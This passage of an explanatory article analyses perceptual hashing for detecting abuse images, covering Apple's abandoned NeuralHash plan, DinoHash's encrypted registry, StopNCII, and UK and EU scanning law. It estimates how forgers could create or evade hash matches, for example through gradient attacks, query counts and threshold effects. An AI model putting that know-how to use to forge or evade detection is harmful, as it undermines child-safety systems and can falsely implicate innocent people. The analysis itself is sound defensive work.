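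Once an embedding hash leaks, attackers can use it almost immediately. The leaked PhotoDNA library could be run, but it did not come with an explanation of how it worked, so Prokos and colleagues had to estimate gradients, which took hours per picture. They expected purely neural functions to be easier targets, because standard software can compute a network's gradients directly. A network's weights and layout are already a complete mathematical description of it, whereas researchers did not produce a comparable description of PhotoDNA until 2026. Forgers produced the first NeuralHash collision within hours of its extraction.

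Recovering from a leak is difficult for both kinds of function. In cryptography, the design is usually public and only a short key is secret, and its owner can replace it quickly. With a secret hash, the whole function is the secret, and every licensed copy contains it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends changing hash functions in response to reverse engineering, but also warns that operators may be unable to convert a database to a new hash. Computing new hashes requires the original pictures, which many operators don't have. Anchored training, which CertPHash used to imitate PhotoDNA, might let them keep the old database while switching to a new function that attackers would have to discover.

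None of this is available when the function has to run on users' devices, and even PhotoDNA now runs on them in some cases. According to Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, the company gave a version to StopNCII.org, a service for people whose intimate pictures others may share without consent. That version lets them create a hash without the picture leaving their device. This protects their privacy, and few victims would want to send such pictures to a company, but it puts at least part of the hashing software on machines that Microsoft doesn't control.

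*Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests disguising the code or running it in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Disguising the code only delays extraction. An enclave might keep the weights hidden, but an attacker who can feed it pictures and read the resulting hashes can still make unlimited private queries with no log, as with the leaked PhotoDNA library. To prevent this, the enclave would also have to conceal the hashes or limit how many pictures it processes. A limit would be awkward on a phone that has to check every photograph its owner saves, because a forger could submit pictures by saving them.

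## Hidden databases, match thresholds and second checks: the argument and the record

A company that has to run its hash on customers' phones can assume that attackers will obtain the function, and can design the rest of the system so that forged matches do little harm. A forged match causes harm only when somebody acts on it, for instance by closing an account or reporting its owner. If the company requires more evidence than a matching hash before doing either, the hash only has to pick out accounts for review, and later checks can remove the forgeries.

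Apple designed its 2021 plan for iCloud Photos along these lines. According to Apple's threat model review, the phone would hash each photograph on its way to iCloud and compare the hash with an encrypted reference database inside the operating system. It would then attach to the photograph a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet containing the result and a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the vouchers of matching photographs only after an account had enough of them, initially 30. A second perceptual hash on Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies, and human reviewers would look at those that passed. If the reviewers saw abuse material, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The owner could then appeal, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021).

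### Comparing hashes without revealing them

The comparison uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the items two lists share without revealing the rest of either list. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's version, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains how it works.

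To illustrate the steps with small numbers, suppose Apple turns every hash into a number and chooses a secret multiplier, 7. If a listed hash becomes 20, Apple stores 7 × 20 = 140 in the table it puts on every phone. It also publishes the multiplier times a standard number, here 7 × 1 = 7.

A phone now hashes a photograph and also gets 20. It looks in the place in the table to which this hash points and finds 140. It then picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calculates

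3 × 20 + 5 × 1 = 65

3 × 140 + 5 × 7 = 455

The phone sends Apple the number 65 and a message encrypted with a key made from 455. Apple multiplies 65 by 7 to get 455 and can decrypt the message. If the photograph's hash had changed to 30 but still pointed to the same place in the table, the phone would have sent 3 × 30 + 5 × 1 = 95 and still used the key made from 455. Apple would have calculated 7 × 95 = 665, which gives the wrong key.

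In general, let α be the secret multiplier, g the standard number, L = αg the number Apple publishes, H the photograph's number and P the table entry. The phone picks random β and γ and calculates Q = βH + γg and S = βP + γL. Apple multiplies Q by α to get βαH + γL. This equals S only if P = αH, which means the photograph's hash is in the table.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the multiplier by division. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplication is easy but nobody knows a practical way to undo it. The phone's owner therefore can't tell whether a table entry is a multiple of the photograph's number, and so can't tell whether the photograph matched. Apple learns nothing about a photograph that doesn't match, because the random numbers make that photograph's key look random.

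A match lets Apple remove only the outer of two layers of encryption. The phone encrypts the low-resolution copies with a second key, splits that key into shares, and puts one share in each voucher. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each voucher holds one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, but only one passes through two, so Apple needs two matching vouchers to find the key. More complicated curves need more points, and Apple learns nothing about the key until it has enough of them.

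Apple could still count the vouchers that passed the first layer, so the phone would add dummy vouchers that always pass it but contain random shares. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, 95 vouchers pass, 25 of them real matches and 70 dummies. If the threshold is 30 real matches, Apple can't open any of the vouchers or tell how many are real.

Apple published favourable reviews of this cryptography by Pinkas and Bellare, both titled *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*. Pinkas describes the techniques as well established and well tested. Bellare writes that a photograph that is not in the database "remains invisible to the system". This holds for ordinary photographs, but private set intersection compares hashes, and a forged picture's hash is in the database even though the picture is not. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the protocol doesn't stop a dishonest phone from increasing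 the number of matches either, and leaves that problem to the rest of the system.

### One in a trillion

Apple calls the required number of matching pictures the match threshold. This differs from the matching threshold, which limits the distance between two hashes. Apple set the match threshold at 30 so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. For safety, it assumed a false match rate of one in a million instead of the 3 in 100 million it had measured, and assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it knew of. Apple describes the margin in the false match rate as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 33.

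If false matches are independent and each photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the number in a library of N photographs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of N/1,000,000. The chance of 30 or more stays below one in a trillion until the library reaches nearly 6 million photographs. At the lower rate Apple measured, the chance for a library of 100,000 photographs is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸.

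However, photographs in one library are not independent. People often take many pictures of the same scene within seconds, and perceptual hashing is designed to give such pictures the same hash. If one photograph in a burst of 30 matches by accident, the others probably will too. Unless the system counts repeated hashes only once, the burst is about as likely to cause a false alarm as a single photograph is to match by accident.

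The false-match rate also depends on what people photograph. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found for celebrity portraits, a library of 50,000 portraits would contain about 29 false matches with a database of a million similar portraits. That number is probably far too high for the real system, since Apple measured a much lower rate against the National Center's actual hashes.

### What a hidden database hides

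Encrypting the database makes forgery harder. If Apple had put the plain hashes on every phone, anyone could have copied them as targets. Storing the SHA-256 of each hash instead would have let an attacker check whether a particular picture was listed. Private set intersection prevents both.

But a forger doesn't need the whole list. Anyone with the function and a copy of a listed picture can compute its hash, and Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that an attacker with a large enough collection of abuse images would probably have some of the hashes in the real database. Possessing such images is a serious crime, which should deter most would-be forgers, but people who trade in them have already committed it. Hashes are also easy to pass on, so a forger could use one without ever possessing the picture. In databases of copyrighted photographs or propaganda, the listed pictures are often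 public, and forgers face no such deterrent.

The forger still wouldn't know which pictures were listed. Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions, and Decentralized Thoughts notes that the table would not have had room for the whole database. The phone also doesn't show whether a forgery has matched. If only a tenth of the forger's targets were listed, they would need about 300 forgeries to get 30 matches.

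### Thirty forgeries instead of one

Requiring 30 matches makes accidental alarms extremely rare because the probabilities of independent accidents multiply, but a forger's work grows only in proportion to the number of matches. Struppek and colleagues forged NeuralHash matches for about 91 per cent of the photographs they tried. At a similar success rate, a forger with known targets would need about 33 attempts to produce 30 matches.

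The forger also doesn't have to repeat this work for each victim. Every phone would have the same hash function and database, so 30 forgeries that trigger an alarm on one account would trigger one on any other. If the system counted copies separately, 30 copies of one forged picture would be enough.

Delivering the forgeries may be harder than making them. All 30 have to end up in the victim's iCloud library, and most people don't save 30 pictures from a stranger. But an acquaintance could share an album of holiday photographs, and a government looking for a protest movement's supporters could circulate many pictures. The match threshold prevents an alarm when someone saves only a few of the pictures, but it also means Apple would not have detected anyone with fewer listed images than the threshold.

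### Joining two hashes with "and" or "or"

A system that adds a second hash can declare a match only when both hashes match, or when either one does. Requiring both makes forgery harder but evasion easier, and accepting either has the opposite effect.

Suppose that an attacker who forges matches and one who evades them each succeed against the first hash 90 per cent of the time and against the second 10 per cent of the time. If success against one hash is independent of success against the other, the combined rates are as follows.

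| Attack | First hash alone | Second hash alone | Both must match | Either may match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged picture matches | 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Altered copy escapes | 90% | 10% | 91% | 9% |

If both hashes must match, a forger has to fool both, but an evader has to defeat only one. If the forger's chances of fooling the two hashes are 0.9 and 0.1, and these are independent, the chance of fooling both is 0.09. Accepting a match on either hash reverses the requirements, so the forger has to fool only one and the evader has to defeat both.

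Ordinary errors follow the same pattern. If each hash misses 5 per cent of edited copies, requiring both to match raises the miss rate to 9.75 per cent, while accepting either lowers it to 0.25 per cent. If each hash has a false match rate of one in a million, requiring both lowers the rate to one in a trillion, while accepting either raises it to about two in a million. Real hashes are unlikely to reach one in a trillion, because two portraits similar enough to match falsely under one hash are more likely than average to do so under the other.

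Apple's plan required a picture to match on both NeuralHash and a second hash. The second ran only on pictures that NeuralHash had already matched, so it could reject forged matches but couldn't catch anything NeuralHash had missed.

Requiring a match on both hashes helps little if the attacker has both functions, because the forger can search for one picture that matches both. In the earlier example of weighted sums over a 224 by 224 picture, flipping 48 bits took a typical change of about 1.1 grey levels. A second 96-bit hash adds another 48 bits to flip, and the formula gives 0.25 × √(96/150,528) ≈ 0.0063, or about 1.6 grey levels. Doubling the number of bits therefore makes the change only 1.4 times as large, assuming that the two hashes respond to unrelated patterns. Matching the hashes from two real networks at once may be harder, but a public second hash probably would not stop forgery.

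### Forgeries against an unseen second hash

Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the second hash away from attackers. Apple planned to run it only on its servers and did not say which function it would use. A forger would not have known whether a picture made to match under NeuralHash also matched under the second hash.

Nobody outside Apple could test this, but Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's forgeries transferred well within a family of networks and very rarely between network-based hashes and simple ones. This suggests that a second hash that uses hand-designed features would reject more forgeries than one that uses another network of the same family.

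Roboflow's Brad Dwyer used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to test one of the first NeuralHash collisions, between a photograph of a dog and an artificial image. He checked which of 10,000 common English words best fitted each image. The words for the photograph included "dog" and several names people give dogs, and those for the artificial image included "generated" and "computed". CLIP clearly distinguished the two, but this was a single pair, and nobody had designed the forgery to fool CLIP or to look natural. Dwyer suggested running such a check before a flagged picture left the phone, which would have given attackers the second network as well.

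The match threshold may also give a forger more chances against the second hash. Apple does not say how many of an account's matching pictures also had to match under the second hash before reviewers looked at them. If one was enough and each forgery had a 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 30 would pass about 96 per cent of the time. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be about 26 per cent. An operator could avoid this by requiring 30 pictures to match under both hashes.

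A second check on the server also requires the operator to see some version of the picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that this calls the promised privacy into question, because the provider must either hold the images unencrypted or be able to decrypt them. Apple's design limited the loss of privacy by revealing only low-resolution copies of matching pictures, and only for accounts over the threshold. A fully encrypted service would have to make a similar exception to its encryption.

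### What reviewers would see

Human review does not depend on any hash, so a reviewer who opened a voucher and saw a kitten would not report the account. Apple says such cases would go to its engineers for analysis. This check would prevent a false report for most of the forgeries that researchers have published.

Apple's reviewers would not have had the original abuse images to compare, so they would judge only whether the low-resolution copy showed abuse. If someone put an innocent picture into the database, a reviewer would reject the match. The check would be less reliable for a forged picture showing lawful adult pornography, because the reviewer would have to judge a person's age from a small, blurred copy, knowing that two hashes had already matched it to abuse material. The National Center could probably discover the mistake by looking at the listed image, but by then Apple would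 have disabled the account.

Apple tested NeuralHash on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches. The result is little evidence about forgery, because nobody had altered the pictures. It is also fairly weak evidence about accidental matches, since if the false-match rate were 6 in a million, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

Even when reviewers reach the right answer, someone at Apple has looked at private pictures that the company promised not to see, and the owner may never find out. Attackers can also overload the reviewers by sending the same forgeries to many people, since each recipient may add another account to review without the attacker having to make new forgeries. The second hash reduces this workload only if it rejects most of the forgeries.

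### An operator who adds other pictures

A dishonest operator, or a government that controls one, could add pictures unrelated to abuse to the database, such as a protest poster, and find out who keeps them. Apple planned several protections against this. The rule requiring two organisations in different jurisdictions would stop any single government from adding an entry through its own organisation alone. Apple would also publish a root hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted database, for each version of its operating system. Users could compare it with the fingerprint shown on their phones to check that Apple had given everyone the same database.

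These measures do not show that the database contains only abuse images. Two governments could cooperate, and Apple claims protection only against groups that collude within one jurisdiction. Two honest organisations could also list the same abuse image after an attacker had altered it to share its hash with an innocent picture, as in the attack that Ofcom described. The root hash would reveal a change to the database but not the database's contents.

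Apple also offered to let outside auditors confirm that it had built the database only from hashes that appeared on both organisations' lists. The auditors would not see the hashes or the pictures, so they would have to trust the organisations' lists. An audit would also not detect the attack that Hintersdorf and colleagues feared, because that attack adds nothing to the database.

Decentralized Thoughts explains that a dishonest operator could also hide extra entries in the encrypted table, because the table needs more places than there are hashes. If the operator declared a million hashes and the table had 1.25 million places, for example, the operator could add up to 250,000 more. The operator can show that it hasn't done this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would establish that a million entries came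 from certified hashes and that the rest were random filler.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes more ways for the public to check such systems. Outside groups could certify that they approve the set of hashes, the operator could prove that particular lawful pictures are not in it, and users could eventually learn that the system had falsely matched their pictures.

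The second of these checks would fit Apple's table well. In the example with a secret multiplier of 7, suppose a protest poster's hash becomes 30. Apple could publish 7 × 30 = 210 and prove it had used the same multiplier as for the table, without revealing the multiplier. Anyone could then see that 210 was not in the table. But the proof would cover only that hash, and a different version of the poster might have another one. Apple would also have to restrict which pictures people could ask about, because a refusal to give a proof would suggest that a picture was listed, and a forger could use this to find good targets.

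Notifying users of false matches would reveal otherwise hidden intrusions, including those caused by forgeries. Forgers would also learn which of their pictures had worked, though a long delay before notification would make this less useful to them.

### Why Apple abandoned the plan

Apple postponed the plan within weeks of announcing it. In December 2022, it said in a statement that it would not go ahead, and that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data" (Gizmodo, *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo*). The following year, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave the company's reasons in a reply to a child safety group (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023).

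According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Neuenschwander's reasons were that scanning could create new openings for data thieves, lead to bulk surveillance, and encourage demands to search other encrypted services. Forged matches are not among the reasons given there. Apple never launched the system, so there are no figures for how many forgeries the second hash would have rejected or how many accounts reviewers would have opened in error. The withdrawal does not show that these checks would have failed, but the claim that they would have made collisions harmless remains untested.

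### DinoHash's encrypted registry

Singhi and colleagues, who designed DinoHash, make a stronger claim for encryption. They propose a registry where companies store hashes of the pictures their AI systems generate, so that anyone can check whether a picture came from one of those systems. They write that hash collision attacks are "impossible to achieve in our framework", because attackers cannot read the stored hashes even if the database leaks.

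The registry uses multi-party fully homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. "Multi-party" means several organisations each hold part of the key, so none can decrypt the registry alone.

A user hashes a picture and encrypts each of the hash's 96 bits before sending them. The server compares the encrypted bits with those of each registry entry using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For the four-bit hashes 1011 and 1001, the result is 0010. The server adds up the 1s to get the Hamming distance and checks whether it is within a threshold such as 8 bits. It then combines the results for all entries into a single encrypted bit, which is 1 if any entry matched. The organisations that share the key decrypt only this bit.

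This protects the stored hashes, but a forger can still obtain a target for a collision without reading the registry. They can use one of the participating AI systems to generate a picture, which the company then registers. Since DinoHash is public, they can compute the picture's hash and try to alter a genuine news photograph so that its hash matches. If they succeed, the registry will wrongly indicate that the photograph is AI-generated.

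Whether a forger would succeed depends on DinoHash's resistance to forgery, which neither its designers nor *Double Down on Defense* measured separately. The forger could confirm a success by querying the registry, which is open to the public. The organisations running it could limit the number of queries, but they couldn't tell when a series of queries came from slightly different versions of one photograph, because the queries are encrypted too.

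Singhi and colleagues also describe a version that splits each hash among several databases instead of using homomorphic encryption. Anyone who submits a query must prove that its hash came from a picture they hold. This stops people from querying invented hashes, but it doesn't stop forgeries, because a forged picture does have the hash the forger submits.

The homomorphic version is also very slow. On a server with 56 virtual processors, comparing one pair of encrypted hashes took 137 milliseconds on average, so searching 1,000 entries would take over two minutes. The same search would take about 7 minutes on a MacBook Pro, at 440 milliseconds per comparison, and about 22 minutes on a laptop using four cores, at 1.3 seconds per comparison. An ordinary computer can compare two unencrypted 96-bit hashes in a few billionths of a second.

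Search time grows in proportion to the number of entries. At the server's speed, searching a million entries would take about 38 hours, and a registry of AI-generated pictures would soon contain far more than that. Many machines can share the work, since none needs to be trusted with the key, but answering one query over a million entries in ten seconds would require nearly 14,000 such servers. Singhi and colleagues suggest searching only part of the registry at a time or using faster methods that split the data among several parties, but they concede that their encrypted search may not be practical at large scale.

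## Which deployment choices reduce exposure

Apple's plan and DinoHash's registry both expose the hash function and hide the reference hashes. An iPhone's owner would not have learned whether a photograph matched, whereas anyone can query the registry and get the result. Every designer has to decide where to put the function, the reference hashes, the matching threshold, the answer to each comparison, and the consequence of a match.

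Hiding the match threshold gives the least protection, because a forger who matches every bit of the target hash doesn't need to know it, and an evader can change more bits than are probably needed. Keeping the hash function secret gives the most, but it makes the system's answers more useful to outsiders, who have little else to learn from.

In the table, "no harder" means no harder than when the attacker has everything.

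| Arrangement | What the attacker has | Collision with a chosen target | Evasion | Inverting reference hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | Function, reference hashes, threshold, answers | No harder | No harder | No harder |
| Model on the device, hidden database | Function and usually the threshold | Somewhat harder, because the attacker needs a target from elsewhere and can't confirm a match | No harder for a picture the attacker already has | Much harder |
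| Hashing on a server | Whatever the service reveals after an upload | Much harder while the function stays secret | Harder, by an amount that varies greatly between hashes | Much harder for outsiders |
| Public model, secret second check | First function only | Harder | No harder if both checks must match | Harder only if the reference hashes are hidden |
| Open provenance registry | Function, threshold, answers, and entries the attacker adds | No harder | No harder | Much harder if the entries stay encrypted |

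Hashing on a server is the only choice that makes all three attacks harder. However, it requires users to send readable pictures to the operator, and it protects only as long as the secret is kept. Several other measures could improve these arrangements, but most of them also work best on a server.

### Mixing in a secret key

A perceptual hash could combine a public design with a secret key, as cryptographic systems do. In NeuralHash, the natural place for a key is the matrix that turns the embedding's 128 numbers into 96 bits. The operator could publish the network, choose the matrix at random and keep it on a server. An attacker could then compute any picture's embedding but not its hash.

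The attacker can respond by aiming at the embedding instead. If a forger brings a picture's embedding within 10 degrees of the target's, hashes made with random planes will differ in 96 × 10/180 ≈ 5.3 bits on average, and in no more than 8 bits for about 91 per cent of keys. An evader doesn't need the key either, because moving the embedding by 45 degrees flips 24 bits on average under any key.

The key forces the forger to match a direction in 128 dimensions instead of 96 signs. This might be an obstacle if the network is robustly trained, because pictures that match a whole robust embedding tend to look like the target. None of the experiments on robust hashes included a key, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

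A key, like randomised matching, works only where attackers can't reach it. The finished hashes must also stay hidden from them, because each bit depends on a single plane described by 128 numbers. Someone who collected a few thousand pictures with their hashes could estimate every plane quite closely.

Keys also make it harder for organisations to share a database. If each company has its own key, somebody with the original pictures has to compute a separate list of hashes for each one. Storing the reference embeddings would let a company change its key without the pictures. At four bytes per number, an embedding takes 512 bytes instead of the hash's 12. The extra storage is trivial, but a leaked embedding would probably reveal more about the picture than a leaked hash.

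### Voting among several hashes

Requiring two hashes to match, or accepting either, trades forgery against evasion. With three hashes, an operator can go by the majority, which may reduce both. If a forger fools each hash 10 per cent of the time, and the three results are independent, the chance of fooling at least two is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. The same sum applies to an evader. But if an attacker beats each hash 90 per cent of the time, the vote raises the success rate to 97.2 per cent. Voting therefore helps hashes that already resist most attacks and makes weak ones slightly worse. White-box evasion of today's embedding hashes is in the second category.

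Independence is a strong assumption, because forgeries transfer between hashes built on related networks. An attacker who has all three hash functions can also search for one picture that satisfies two of them. An ensemble should therefore combine different kinds of hash and keep at least two of them secret. The operator has to maintain three reference lists, all computed from the original pictures. Anyone who steals the lists gets about three times as many bits for reconstructing each picture.

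### Limiting and watching queries

A query limit works only if the hash function is on a server and accounts are hard to obtain in bulk. With a limit of 1,000 uploads a day, a thousand accounts could make the two million queries needed for a PhotoDNA forgery in two days. The same limit would make a new customer with 50,000 photographs wait 50 days to back them up.

An operator could instead look for suspicious sequences of uploads. Successive attempts at a forgery are slight variations on one picture, so their hashes lie close together. A burst of holiday photographs also produces similar hashes, so the alarm can't be too sensitive. Spotting these sequences requires the operator to keep a record of innocent people's uploads. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the law that currently permits voluntary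 scanning of messages in the EU, calls for providers to delete data once they no longer strictly need it, even when a scan finds nothing, so an operator would have to argue that the record was strictly necessary for detecting abuse.

The EU law also limits how far a service can hide the results of its checks. Providers must tell users how to seek redress when they remove content or block an account, so a forger who tests a picture may learn that it worked. The forger could lose an account with each test. That makes a search that needs millions of tests impractical, but it doesn't prevent the forger from checking a finished forgery.

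### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave in a phone's processor could give the hash function some of the protection it has on a server if the enclave hid both the weights and the hashes and limited private queries. But an attacker who extracted the weights from one phone would have the weights used on every phone, and attackers could target the oldest phone that still ran the software.

An enclave can also provide attestation, a signed statement of which program produced a hash. This stops a modified app from sending an invented hash, but it doesn't prove that the app hashed the picture the user then sent. Older phones may not have the hardware, and outside researchers can no longer inspect the function.

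Enclaves could instead run on the operator's servers. The phone would encrypt each picture for the enclave, which would hash it, compare it and release it to staff only if it matched. The hash function would stay secret, and employees couldn't browse pictures that didn't match. Users would have to trust the chip's maker and the program in the enclave. In an end-to-end encrypted service, where only the sender and recipient can read messages, the phone would still send a copy of every picture to an outside machine that can decrypt it.

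### Replacing the model

Replacing the hash function makes old forgeries useless unless they also match under the new one. To make such matches unlikely, the new function should start from a different network, not just a retrained version of the old one.

When the hash function runs on users' devices, attackers can begin extracting each new version the day it arrives. If extraction takes two weeks, a function that changes once a year is exposed for 50 of 52 weeks, and one that changes every four weeks is exposed half the time. Making the first forgeries then takes only hours.

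At 100 pictures a second, computing the new reference hashes for a million pictures takes less than three hours. Getting the original pictures is harder. Anchored training doesn't need them, but it preserves accidental collisions.

An operator without the originals could run the old and new hash functions together for a while. Whenever an upload matched an old hash and a reviewer confirmed it, the operator would compute the new hash from that upload. Widely shared pictures would move to the new list first, and rare ones might never move. As long as a match on the old list was enough to flag an upload, pictures forged to match the old hashes would still be flagged.

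Frequent replacement may also face a legal obstacle. The EU law requires a data protection assessment and consultation with the supervisory authority for each specific technology. If authorities counted every new model as a different technology, replacing the model every four weeks would be impractical.

### One forgery with three consequences

None of these measures stops every forged match, so the harm depends on what the operator does with one. A service might normally get 1,000 genuine matches and one accidental false match a day. If a forger circulates a picture that 10,000 people save, only 1,000 of that day's 11,001 matches are genuine, or about 9 per cent.

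If the service reports every match to the police, 10,000 innocent people come under suspicion, and only one in every eleven reports is a real case. Because a search of someone's home can't be undone, a person should look at each picture before the service reports the picture's owner. At 30 seconds per picture, that day's matches would take about 92 hours to review.

Reviewers could save time by dismissing the forgery once and using its SHA-256 hash to clear identical files, but a forger can defeat this by changing one pixel in each copy. The service can't exempt the forgery's perceptual hash, because that would also exempt the listed abuse image, which has the same hash. The service would need a different perceptual hashing algorithm to tell the two images apart.

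If the system only blocks matches automatically, the 10,000 people can't upload a picture that a stranger sent them, and most lose very little. The more serious risk is that a corrupted reference database blocks a picture people want to share, such as a photograph of a protest. The block then lasts until somebody complains and a person reviews the picture. A quick appeal repairs much of the harm, so an operator can reasonably accept a looser threshold for blocking than for reporting to the police.

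A provenance label has different risks. If a forged match causes a genuine news photograph to be labeled "AI-generated", the photographer can contest the label by producing the original file or other photographs of the same scene. By then, many people may have dismissed the picture. People who make fakes can also contest correct labels, so the operator needs evidence before removing one.

Showing the registered picture beside the labelled one would let viewers recognize a forged match, because the two pictures would show different scenes. This is possible for AI-generated pictures, which are mostly lawful to display, though the people who generated them may want to keep them private. DinoHash's registry can't support this comparison because its answers don't identify the matching entry.

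### Hashing on the victim's device

StopNCII.org, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, divides the work between devices and servers. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the victim's device sends only a hash, which participating platforms compare with the pictures on their systems. They remove any match that breaks their policy. SWGfL, the British nonprofit that runs the service, says a match goes to moderation before any removal.

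The arrangement gives less protection against someone determined to share the pictures, who usually already has them and might get the hashing software by opening a case. It has no effect on sites that don't take part. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* lists Google, Meta, Reddit, Snap and X among the partners.

StopNCII never receives the picture, so it can't check that a hash belongs to an intimate image. Someone could register an ordinary portrait of a politician without forging anything. Moderation by the platforms prevents this from being used for censorship, but a platform that removed every match automatically would lose that protection.

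Changing the hash function would be especially difficult for StopNCII. It has no pictures to hash again, so victims would have to return and repeat the process. Some will have deleted the pictures, and others will not want to look at them again.

British rules are about to make such matching more common. Ofcom announced on 18 May, in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), that it would recommend hash matching to certain services, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* applies the measure to large services at medium or high risk of intimate image abuse and to high-risk file-sharing services, among others. Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to Parliament's approval.

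Ofcom argues that hash matching already works for services that use it and that wider use would reduce the number of intimate pictures people share and see without consent. Platforms can match pictures on their own servers, where the sharer doesn't see the distance between a picture's hash and a reference hash. But wider use also means more companies hold the reference hashes, and a leak from any of them could let somebody reconstruct rough outlines of the original pictures.

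Ofcom is also preparing to use a power to require accredited detection technology. It published its final advice in May 2026, but the government must approve minimum standards of accuracy before anyone can accredit a product. Those standards should include tests by attackers who have the hash function, because tests on ordinary pictures alone would miss the main weakness of a published hash.

### Detecting nudity on children's devices

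Another British proposal does put detection on devices, but without hash matching. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* (June 2026), the Home Office gave companies such as Apple and Google three months to block nude pictures across children's phones and tablets. Adults would be able to turn the block off by verifying their age. On 9 September, Britain's culture department, DCMS, announced in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) that the government would legislate.

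To block a picture that a child has just taken, the device needs a classifier that judges what the picture shows. The classifier has no reference database, so an attacker has no stored hashes to match or invert. A white-box attacker can still study the network and look for pictures it misclassifies. Under the announced plan, the device blocks the picture, which limits the harm of a false alarm as long as nobody adds reporting to the police.

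Supporters want the protection to work before a picture leaves the phone. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026) quotes Chris Sherwood, head of the child protection charity NSPCC, as saying children "cannot face more delays". Apple and Google say they already offer protections and are working with officials on more. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, calls the aim noble but objects to digital identity checks and what it describes as surveillance software. The government has not yet decided which devices the law would cover.

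### Known and new material in the EU

The EU's negotiations concern both hash matching and classifiers. An earlier law that let messaging and email providers scan voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026. Governments approved its replacement in July, and it will apply until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a German news report of 2 December.

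The law excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning checks a picture on the phone before the app encrypts it. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the exclusion rules out such scanning. Providers that rely on the law can therefore keep their hash functions on servers.

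Researchers have made collisions for PhotoDNA and recovered the rough shapes of pictures from its hashes. Its hashes are therefore neither "unique" nor "non-reconvertible", though the European Parliament and Council of the EU describe a hash as a "unique, non-reconvertible digital signature".

The rule on human review has a related weakness. The law requires a person to verify suspected grooming, and material not previously identified as abuse, before a company forwards it. It does not require this for known images, although Bluewin reports that the rule covers every suspected case. A forged picture is previously unidentified material, but the software flags it as a known image, and the provider can discover the error only by looking at it. The law does require human oversight and intervention "where necessary", which a cautious provider could read as a duty to look at every match.

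Providers also have to handle complaints, correct errors and publish yearly figures on false matches for each technology they use. These figures should make it easier to compare hash matching with classifiers, although providers can count only the errors they discover.

Matching known images by perceptual hash produces far fewer accidental false alarms than trying to detect new material. More than 600 scientists argue in an open letter, reported in TechRadar's *Chat Control*, that nobody can currently build a reliable detector of new material or grooming with error rates "below a few percent". At 2 per cent, a million innocent pictures would produce 20,000 false alarms, whereas at the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash, it would take about 33 million pictures to produce one. Deliberate forgery removes much of this advantage, because the forger chooses how many false matches to create.

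The permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German cable of 18 November, which reported that at least nine governments wanted to let providers search for known pictures, new pictures and grooming. Several others supported only the first two, and some supported only known pictures. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and to specific users, with a judge's approval.

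Supporters of broad scanning argue that targeted searches would miss too much. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told TechRadar that searching only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. Her colleague Dan Sexton has called the scientists' technical objections "misconceptions" about how detection works. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that, when the earlier law was about to lapse, the head of the EU's police agency stressed the importance of material found by companies to criminal investigations.

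Critics object to searching people who aren't suspected of anything. The German bar association argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies conduct it voluntarily. The scientists add that known-image matching is easy to evade and can lead to false accusations, and that client-side scanning would undermine encryption.

Parliament's position would greatly reduce the reach of a forgery. If 10,000 people who were not under investigation saved a forged picture, nobody would scan their accounts. But a real abuse image in one of those accounts would also go unnoticed.

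In December, it again became uncertain where the matching would take place. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but a document leaked on 1 December contained a proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The bar association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Providers that adopted it would have to put a hash function or classifier on users' phones, where attackers could extract it. The negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December.
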